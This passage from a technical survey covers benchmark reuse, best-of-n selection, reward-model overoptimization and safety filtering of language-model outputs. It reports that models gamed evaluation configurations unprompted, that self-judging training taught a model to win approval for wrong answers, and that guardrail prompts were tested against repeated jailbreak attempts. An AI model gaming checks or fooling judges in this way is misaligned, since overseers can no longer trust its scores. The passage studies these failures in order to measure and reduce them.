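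One way to protect a test set is therefore to reveal less about it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a method for competitions in which people repeatedly submit models and see their scores. The method reports a new, rounded score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Failed attempts then reveal very little, and the number of possible improvements is limited because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

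Suppose there are 1,000 submissions and 100,000 test items. If the organiser reports every score exactly, about 17,000 bits can leak, and the best score may overstate true accuracy by up to 24 points. With the Ladder and a margin of three points, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the error to about 7.6 points. For t submissions and m test items, the error is at most on the order of (log(tm)/m)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(t)/m), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance.

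Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version with AI agents that develop machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. With 50 attempts and 5,000 test items, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. Counting all the feedback as 50 unrestricted bits would give a margin of about 6 points. The restricted agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

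Bertran and colleagues also suggest why reusing test sets often does less damage than the theory allows. They had an AI system summarise the agents' strategies in prompts of 32 or 64 tokens, and gave each prompt to a new agent that couldn't see the test data. The new agents largely matched the original results, which suggests that the successful strategies contained little information about particular test items. When the researchers let agents see the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10% better on that data than on held-out data. Those gains disappeared when new agents worked from short prompts.

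This evidence is encouraging, but its guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, the limit for a 32-token prompt is still about 20 points, because the calculation treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that if a benchmark tracks the best result under many weightings of several criteria, every submission can leak information, even though the benchmark reports only improvements. Safety tests often have several criteria, so the Ladder may not protect them.

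The same idea can make certification possible during an adaptive search. Jawad and colleagues' second method rewrites guardrail prompts in response to earlier certification results. It first uses the training data to guess a limit on a prompt's missed-attack rate. If the held-out data support the guess, the method reveals only that fact. Otherwise it reveals a rounded estimate and uses part of a fixed budget. This method certified a prompt in all 12 combinations, including the four where none of the original 20 prompts was certified. But it could be overcautious. In one case with a 10% limit, its prompt missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless requests, while the simpler method's prompt missed 6% of attacks and let through 84% of harmless requests.

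### Worst-case and average information

Counting bits can overstate how much a search's output reveals about the test data. Dwork and colleagues therefore define *max-information*, which is at most k bits if seeing the search's output never makes any possible test set more than 2ᵏ times as likely as before. The chance of a bad outcome, such as a badly inflated score, is then at most 2ᵏ times what it would be if the test data were independent of the search. Best-of-n has a similar limit on how much it can multiply an output's probability. When several steps use the same test data, their max-information adds up.

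Adding random noise can limit how much held-out scores reveal about the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* compares a candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it only confirms that they agree. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with noise added. The number of candidates it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit is at most roughly the square of that size.

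Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use an average measure instead. They take the mutual information, I, between the choice of winner and the errors in the scores. If each score's error has a spread of at most σ and light tails, they prove that:

average inflation ≤ σ√(2I)

I is measured in natural units, so one bit is 0.69. If the team chooses a candidate without looking at the scores, I is zero and there is no inflation. If it takes the best of n equally good candidates, I is ln n, and the limit for 1,024 candidates is 3.7σ, a little above the true average of about 3.25σ. If it picks at random from the top tenth, I is only ln 10 and the limit is 2.1σ. I is also lower when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because that candidate would win with almost any test set, however many others the team tried.

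Mutual information is useful for estimating average inflation but gives only a weak bound on the chance of rare disasters, for the same reason as KL divergence. Dwork and colleagues note that one bit of mutual information can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to about 2.5%. One bit of max-information can raise it only to two in a million.

### Errors that no correction repairs

All these methods correct for luck in the test results, but not for a check that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that 0.1% of unsafe programs contain a kind of back door that the reviewer can't recognise, however strict its threshold. Among 1,024 unsafe programs, the chance that at least one has such a back door and passes is 64%, the same as the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe programs passes an uncorrected check with a 5% false acceptance rate. Bonferroni would require a false acceptance rate of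 about 0.005%, which this reviewer can't reach.

Guarantees based on labelled data depend on the accuracy of the labels. In their question-answering experiments, Gui, Jin and Ren counted an answer as aligned if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. By the usual version of that measure, "It was not Lincoln" would count as aligned when the correct answer is "Lincoln". The guarantee about the share of accepted answers that meet the criterion would still hold, but an answer could meet the criterion and be wrong.

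An adaptive search can also find features of the test that are unrelated to real quality. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that advanced language models, searching for programs that score well, exploited the configurations used in the evaluation without being prompted to cheat. The task description can reveal those configurations, so limiting the feedback from scores wouldn't prevent this. Adding test items with the same configurations wouldn't expose it either.

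A certificate also doesn't cover conditions that differ from the test. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate theirs. Their certificate covers only single attempts, but attackers can search over many. When the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, a guardrail prompt from an ordinary optimiser let at least one attempt through for about 80% of attacks. A prompt that their adaptive method had certified at the 10% limit did so for at most 7%, though the certificate didn't guarantee this.

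## Experiments: outputs chosen by reward models and AI judges

In theory, a longer search can improve the chosen output, make it worse or leave it much the same. To find out which happens with a real check, researchers compare the check's scores with a trusted measure at many values of n. In most of these experiments, they draw one large pool of answers to each request and score every answer with both the check and the trusted measure. They then calculate what best-of-n would have chosen for each n up to the size of the pool.

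### One pool for every n

The obvious alternative is to run best-of-n many times from scratch and average the results. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, calls this very wasteful. Each run of best-of-64 uses 64 answers to select one, and the researchers can't reuse those answers to study best-of-32.

Its solution is to average over every possible group of n answers from the pool. Suppose the pool has M answers, ranked by the check from worst to best, and Tᵢ is the trusted score of the answer ranked i-th from the bottom. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is:

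average quality of best-of-n ≈ the sum, from i = n to M, of Tᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

A pool of M answers contains C(M, n) possible groups of n. The i-th answer, counting up from the lowest-ranked, ranks highest in C(i − 1, n − 1) of them, because the other n − 1 members must all rank below it. The estimate is unbiased because each group is a sample of n independent draws. It is also at least as precise as an estimate from splitting the same pool into separate groups, because it doesn't depend on how the answers are split.

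For example, suppose the check ranks a pool of five answers from worst to best, and their trusted scores in that order are 2, 5, 6, 8 and 3. For n = 2, their weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the average trusted score is 5.3. For n from 1 to 5, the averages are 4.8, 5.3, 4.8, 4.0 and 3.0. A little searching helps here, but a longer search usually picks the fifth answer, which the check overrates.

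In a pool of M answers, the top answer's weight is n/M, so when n equals M, the estimate for that request depends on a single answer. Reliable results need a pool much larger than n, or many requests. Rare faults are also easy to miss. A pool of 2,000 answers has only an 18% chance of containing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 draws.

The method needs fewer answers but more trusted scores, because it uses scores for much of the pool and not just for a few winners. If the trusted measure is human judgement, this requires many human ratings. WebGPT therefore used a second reward model, trained on separate data. This model predicted human preferences well for n up to 64, but the paper expects it to be too optimistic for much larger n, because the search would eventually select for its errors too.

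### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* took this substitution further. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the truth, and called it the "gold" model. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then chose answers with a small model and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

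The gold score first rose and then fell as the search grew. For best-of-n, it followed this formula:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each small reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For instance, if the gain peaks at about 54 candidates, where the KL divergence is 3 nats, it disappears at 12 nats, or about 440,000 candidates. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also fit searches of up to 60,000.

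Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more searching was possible before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same.

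Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the search reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall.

An artificial gold model makes such experiments affordable, but it can't reveal errors made by the human raters whose ratings it was trained on. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer, the gold model will probably score it highly, and the experiment will count it as good. The gold and small models also had the same architecture, so they may share weaknesses that a different measure would expose. For both reasons, true quality could start to decline before measured quality does.

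### Unit tests with gaps

Programming tasks offer a more objective measure, because researchers can run each program. In the experiments described earlier, Stroebl and colleagues used a benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests as the trusted measure. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

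Because the search kept the first program that passed, even unlimited attempts couldn't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that were right. For example, if 80% of a weak model's passing programs are right, more attempts can never bring it level with a stronger model that writes a correct program 85% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weak models couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts, because weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often.

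The incorrect programs that passed the original tests also tended to be worse in ways that neither set of tests measured, such as ignoring the requested naming style. If the researchers had also used the original tests to measure success, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

The results depend on the tests. Most of the difference between models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. People had written all the original tests, and the study did not cover tests written by AI models, which could have different gaps and could also reject correct programs.

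### Finding the best n

If quality rises and then falls, a team could look for the peak and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a theorem to justify this. As the number of candidates n grows, the average true quality either always moves in one direction or reverses exactly once.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows quality to depend on the check's score in any way. Suppose answers are bad below the median score, good from there to the 99th percentile, bad from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. The chance that the highest-scoring of n answers is good is 49% for n = 1, 90% for n = 10, 10% for n = 1,000 and nearly 100% for n = 100,000. The conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without knowing that, a team can't assume that a trend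 will continue beyond the largest n it tested.

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak, needs trusted scores for a sample of answers. It converts the check's scores to percentiles and finds the n at which a slight increase in n would no longer improve average quality. At n = 100, a slight increase makes answers above about the 99th percentile more likely to be chosen and the rest less likely. At the peak, the gain from choosing the top answers more often equals the loss from choosing the others less often.

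One test used 60,000 answers to a single request, with the relationship between score and quality deliberately reversed among the top scores. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n still achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. Another experiment applied small reward models, trained on a gold model's preferences, to 800 requests with 12,600 answers each. In the runs where quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. If a reward model is wrong throughout, it is best not to select among the answers at all.

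Tuning n with the trusted measure makes that measure part of the selection process, so the team needs new requests for the final audit. The n that works best on average can also be wrong for a particular request, since some requests have far more misleading answers than others.

### Is best-of-n a good rule?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why the number of candidates, n, can be too small or too large. Too few candidates may not include a good answer, while too many give the check's errors more influence over the choice. Suppose the check's typical (root-mean-square) error is ε on answers sampled without selection. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε² and their average error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit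 on average error is 0.04 for four candidates and 0.2 for 100. For 2,500 candidates it is 1, the largest error possible on that scale, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The number of candidates needed depends on how often the original model gives good answers, which the researchers call *coverage*. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal if no good answer has to become very much more likely than it is under the original model. Tasks with right or wrong answers meet this condition when right answers are reasonably common. For example, if 5% of the model's answers are right, making each right answer 20 times as likely is enough to always give a right one.

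Other tasks may require a large increase for a few excellent answers. In the worst such cases, the loss from a well-tuned best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.001 would lead to a loss of about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues' alternative, sets a cutoff score and chooses among the answers above it, with probability proportional to how far each exceeds the cutoff. A setting called β limits how much more likely any answer can become, much as a quantilizer does. Extra candidates help place the cutoff accurately but don't make the selection more extreme.

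The researchers tested both methods on pools of 20,000 answers per request. On grade-school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 made the language model Phi-3-Mini about 5.6% less accurate than a single draw, while the pessimistic method left its accuracy about the same. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

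Block later took a more favourable view of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so squared error is an odd way to judge the check. They instead measure how often the check ranks two answers wrongly, and judge best-of-n by its *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer beats a fresh one. By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. Too large an n can still make the results worse, and they propose a variant that provably avoids this.

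A team should not judge safety by the win rate alone, because unsafe answers to one request in 1,000 can lower a system's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much harm they do.

### Judges that agree on average but choose badly

Many teams use a general language model as the judge and first check how well its scores match trusted ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading. The study used 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, with four answers to each. Across all the answers, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. But choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have.

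Most of the agreement was about which requests tended to get good answers, which doesn't help to choose between four answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice between them has an expected value of 0.74.

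Landesberg compared five judges on about 500 of the requests:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a request | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Better judges exist, but the choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each request, the overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart. Rescaling its scores to match the reference scores wouldn't help it distinguish them, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

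In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better than scoring them separately. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter best-of-4 test with a fixed computing budget.

In the setup closest to ordinary best-of-n, a single model wrote all four answers to each request. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2% of the possible gain. This result is very uncertain because there were only 24 requests. The reference scores also came from another AI model.

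Searching over many outputs with a judge this weak is mostly wasted effort. Searching lowers confidence that the chosen output is safe more when a judge reliably approves a particular kind of wrong answer.

### Approval rises while success stays flat

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, wrote 16 programs for each problem. The same model then judged all 1,920 programs, given only the problem and the code. The trusted measure was a set of unit tests. Zhou calculated the results for each n by averaging over every possible group of n programs, breaking ties at random among those the judge accepted.

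With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the rate at which the programs passed the tests. With 16 programs per problem, the gap was 58.8 points (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 66.9). The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so the judge's approval rate must have risen from about 47% to about 88%. Two more pools of newly written programs gave similar results.

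With one candidate, 27% of the programs were correct and the judge approved 47%, so at most about 57% of the approved programs can be correct. With 16 candidates, the same calculation gives at most about 33%. The judge's approval became much weaker evidence that a program was correct, even though the chosen programs were no worse.

Differences between problems probably explain much of this. If the model can't solve a problem, all 16 programs are wrong, and a judge that accepts 30% of wrong programs at random will accept at least one of them more than 99% of the time. On problems the model usually solves, choosing among 16 programs can improve the success rate only slightly.

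The gap can't exceed the share of chosen answers that are wrong. At n = 16 that share was 0.71, so a large gap was possible. A model that answers 95% of requests correctly can have a gap of at most 0.05. Today's best models would therefore have much smaller gaps on these problems, but they could have large ones on problems at the limit of their ability. Their remaining errors might also be harder to spot, or their judges might be better at spotting them. Experiments with small models can't show which effect is stronger.

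Zhou found a similar pattern in competition mathematics, where a model judging 16 of its own answers to each of 30 problems had a gap of 0.348. This result is less reliable because about a third of the answers had no readable final result.

The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs, its approval rate for the winners was 0.106 below their success rate under strict instructions and 0.722 above it under more lenient ones. Trying several wordings until the judge approves is also a form of search, and it could therefore create a large gap between the approval and success rates.

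### Why a panel of judges shares the error

Requiring several judges to agree can reduce errors, but the judges may make the same mistakes. Zhou had three judges from two model families assess the wrong programs. Individually, the judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of these programs. All three judges accepted the same 16%, compared with the roughly 7% expected if their mistakes were independent.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to the same signs of quality, such as clean structure and confident reasoning. Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, with independent errors within each group. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were fully independent, three judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept 36.5%. For ten judges,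 the rate would be 0.1% with fully independent errors, but here it is 17%. Extra judges therefore help far less than their individual error rates suggest.

Zhou proves a general version of this. Suppose judges are more likely to accept more plausible answers, and an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. Then no rule for combining the votes can reliably reject wrong answers that all the judges find convincing. A longer search is more likely to produce such answers.

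Training can deliberately produce wrong answers that AI judges accept. Zhou repeatedly trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer answers it had judged correct itself. The model had to answer grade-school math problems without showing its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training, it approved 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families accepted 44% of its wrong answers before training and 55% to 65% afterwards.

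Using the panel's approval as the training signal raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had played no part in the training accepted 85%, up from 56%. A judge kept out of the selection is therefore not necessarily trustworthy, because it may make the same mistakes as the other judges.

When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 76 to 88% and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. Suppressing the reasoning therefore made the problem look larger than it would be in ordinary use, but it gave Zhou many errors to study on problems with known answers.

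### Making the judge answer first

The most effective remedy in these experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and accept the candidate only if the two matched. In a test on 128 of the mathematics problems, this reduced the judge's false acceptance rate from 72% to 1.2%. The judge with the 72% rate was told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, but did not have to write down its own answer first.

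Having the judge solve each problem independently works because a wrong candidate can then pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can make that mistake on at most 7% of them. A judge that scores a candidate directly has no such limit, because a convincing wrong answer can influence its reasoning. When the judge was only asked to check the answer, its error rate was ten times the limit, which suggests that it was not solving the problems independently.

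Using this stricter judge as the training signal also prevented the earlier failure. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

On the programming problems, the benefit of committing first depended on the judge's ability. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first cut the gap at n = 16 from 0.378 to 0.227. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. A judge with 14 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 8 billion.

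The 8-billion-parameter judge had no gap when it assessed only one program, but a gap of 0.227 appeared after a search over 16. A team that tested the judge only on single programs would have missed this gap and concluded that its approval rate was accurate.

The method is hardest to use where teams may need it most. A judge that can't solve a problem can't use the method to check a stronger model's answer, and a judge and a model with similar training may make the same mistake. The method also needs answers that the judge can compare, such as numbers. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a marking scheme or write tests that a program can run, but has not yet tried this.

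## Experiments: filtering for safety, then choosing the best-rated

Developers who want answers that are both safe and useful often use two checks. The system draws n candidates, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining candidate that a reward model scores highest. If none pass the safety check, the system returns no answer.

Errors in the two checks can combine when the safety model passes an unsafe candidate and the reward model then ranks it first. Wachi and colleagues use the term *safety hacking* for cases where the system returns an unsafe output that passed the filter. Despite the name, this can happen even if the model that wrote the output isn't trying to fool anyone.

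### When unsafe candidates win the ranking

Pick any score t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the probability that a single draw is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for n independent draws:

chance of an unsafe choice ≥ (1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no safe passing candidate scores above t. The second is the chance that no passing candidate, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The difference is the chance that at least one unsafe passing candidate scores above t and no safe one does, in which case an unsafe candidate must win. Similar reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ + (1 − a − b)ⁿ. Both limits hold for every t, so we can choose the t that makes each one tightest.

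Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draw. If t is the highest safe score, a is zero and the lower limit is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With 100 candidates, at least 63% of the chosen outputs are therefore unsafe, and with 500, at least 99% are.

In a less extreme case, where a search contains on average 0.1 safe candidates and three unsafe ones above some score, the winner is unsafe at least 85% of the time. As n grows, the chance of an unsafe choice approaches 100% if there is a rising threshold above which the expected number of safe candidates shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Normally distributed errors meet this condition if they have a wider spread on unsafe candidates.

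In the toy model described earlier, for example, errors were five times as wide on unsafe candidates as on safe ones, and the rate of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% to 99.96% at 8,192 candidates. When the errors were only three times as wide, the rate at 8,192 was 70%. With equal widths, unsafe candidates were no longer chosen by the time there were 32 candidates, because they were worse on average and didn't have larger errors to offset that.

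A filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose one output in 10,000 is unsafe, the filter passes it, and the reward model rates it very slightly above the safe ones, but both models are exactly right about everything else. The filter's typical (root-mean-square) error is then at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a search over 30,000 candidates returns an unsafe output 95% of the time. A search over 16 candidates returns one only 0.16% of the time, so errors this rare matter mainly in very large searches.

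### The test with language models

To test real checks, Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, answer 714 harmful requests from three public test sets 256 times each. An answer passed the filter if Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, rated it at least 95% likely to be safe. As the trusted measure, the researchers used a classifier released with HarmBench, one of the test sets. They used a reward model called Beaver to rank the answers that passed, then repeated the ranking with a newer one called Skywork. In another run, they replaced Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma.

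The table shows how often the chosen answer was unsafe, leaving out cases where no candidate passed the filter. The last two columns split the figure for 256 candidates into its two possible causes, with small differences due to rounding.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, n = 1 | Unsafe, n = 256 | No safe answer passed | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
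| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Llama Guard as the filter, eight bits of selection multiplied the risk by about 1.5 when Beaver ranked the outputs and lowered it by a quarter when Skywork ranked them. In theory, that much selection could have multiplied a small risk by up to 256.

When n is 1, an unsafe answer can be chosen only because no safe one is available. This becomes rarer as n grows, since a large pool nearly always contains a safe answer that passes the filter. The increase with Beaver therefore came from unsafe answers that outscored safe ones. Such cases can't occur when n is 1, so a rise in them doesn't by itself mean that a larger n is less safe. With Skywork, they rose to 5.3% while the total rate of unsafe choices fell.

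The comparison between the two reward models is better evidence because both runs used the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. The ranking must therefore account for the whole difference between 13.4% and 6.8%. Even so, an unsafe answer could be chosen only if the filter had wrongly passed it.

The ShieldGemma run provides weaker support. The unsafe rate rose by 2.7 percentage points, which is not much larger than the standard errors of the two rates (1.0 and 1.3 points), although the comparison is more precise than those errors suggest because both rates use the same requests. The rates also exclude requests for which no candidate passed the filter, which hides part of the increase. These made up 14% of requests with one candidate and 1% with 256. If returning nothing counts as safe, the share of all requests that ended in an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

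### Why the two reward models differed

How the reward models were trained may explain the difference. Beaver comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), in which Dai, Pan and colleagues trained one model to predict which answers people find more helpful and another to predict which are more harmful. They told the raters to judge the two qualities independently. In one of their examples, a detailed answer to how to become a serial killer ranks as more helpful than a refusal. Wachi and colleagues ranked answers using only the helpfulness model, which would favour such an answer if the filter let it through.

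Skywork's developers trained it on 26 million selected comparisons between answers, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports strong results on safety tests as well as on general quality. If a reward model also gives unsafe answers low scores, the system has a second chance to reject them. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that among answers that passed the filter, unsafe ones reached higher scores than safe ones under Beaver, and the reverse was true under Skywork. This pattern holds only for the scores they could observe, so Skywork might still overrate some kind of unsafe answer that appears once in 100,000 draws.

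All the requests in this test were harmful, so the 9.1% base rate is probably far higher than it would be in ordinary use. With ordinary requests, the filter's errors could be so rare that a pool of 256 answers contains none.

### How reliable are the safety labels?

The HarmBench classifier is itself an AI model and makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and compared other judges with those labels. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. These figures overstate the error rate for typical answers, because the sample included only answers the first judge had flagged, which left out refusals that are easy to classify.

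Random labelling errors would make the difference between Beaver and Skywork harder to detect but wouldn't reverse it. Errors related to style could create a false difference, for instance if Beaver prefers a kind of harmless answer that the classifier mistakes for a harmful one. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise such a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

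Searching can also pick out harmless answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts to get a harmful answer and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it became the least successful after a correction for the judge's mistakes of this kind.

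### A test with simulated robots

Robot simulations don't need a classifier, because a program can check directly whether a movement breaks a safety rule. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A simulator with deliberate errors predicted each movement's result, and the same simulator without the errors served as the trusted measure.

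In one test, the researchers added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the simulator's predicted positions of objects. They discarded movements that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the best predicted progress on the task. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may come from harder decisions, because the count for five candidates excludes 268 decisions in which none of the first five passed the safety check, while the count for 75 includes them.

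Searching over more candidates still made the robot slightly safer overall. In their main experiments, Khattar and colleagues added the safety and progress scores instead of filtering. Across 60 tasks and three types of simulator error, the share of runs that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an error-free simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the simulator errors removed about four-fifths of the possible improvement.

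In some groups of tasks, more candidates did make the robot less safe. In one group involving simulated human hands, the share of runs with a violation rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. However, the researchers picked these groups after seeing the results, which is another form of selection.

### Limiting how strongly the search favours high scores

Wachi and colleagues propose a remedy, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which applies the pessimistic selection of Huang and colleagues to the candidates that pass the filter. It first clips extreme scores to a range of width R. As in the original method, a candidate's chance of being picked is then proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the average excess, counting candidates below it as zero, equals a chosen number β. A larger β makes the candidates' chances more equal.

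No candidate then becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as in a purely random choice among those that pass. If κ is the unsafe share of passing candidates, the chi-squared limit gives:

risk of the chosen output ≤ κ + √((R/β) · κ(1 − κ))

This holds for any n. In the toy model, κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, so the formula gives a limit of 34%. The maximum factor of 5 gives a tighter limit of 12.5%. The measured rate never exceeded 2.4%, even with 8,192 candidates. Reducing β to 0.02 made the method more like ordinary best-of-n and raised the rate at 8,192 candidates to 15%.

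The guarantee is much less useful if the filter often makes mistakes. With a κ of 9.1%, even a rule that can at most double each candidate's probability could return an unsafe answer 18% of the time. That is more than the 13.4% that plain best-of-n reached with Beaver and 256 candidates.

With Skywork, the remedy chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, so choosing more evenly lost part of that benefit. By the theorem, a rule that stays close to a random choice can't make the risk much higher or much lower than κ. The remedy therefore protects against a bad reward model but can make the chosen answer less safe when the reward model is good.

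Khattar and colleagues tested a similar rule, soft best-of-n, on their robots with 75 candidates. They tried several settings under three types of simulator error. The best setting for each type reduced the share of runs with a violation from 7.8% to 5.2%, from 9.5% to 7.2%, and from 9.8% to 8.2%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the settings were compared on the same tasks and no single setting was best for all three types.

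### Guarantees that rely on a learned safety score

Several other methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these cover only the safety model's score, so an unsafe answer that the safety model rates as safe doesn't count as a violation.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the filter with a penalty. The method ranks candidates by reward − λ × harm score, where the harm score is learned. A small set of requests is enough to estimate the λ at which the average harm score just meets a chosen limit. This λ is simple to search for because, in the paper's theoretical model, raising λ never raises the average harm score.

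Given enough requests and sampled answers, the estimate is provably close to the ideal λ with high probability. The proof assumes that the scores are bounded, that some policy can meet the limit with some margin, and that the requests resemble those in later use. Even then, the limit applies to the average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. The theory also describes a gradual reweighting of all possible answers, which best-of-n only approximates, so a λ that suits one number of candidates may not suit another.

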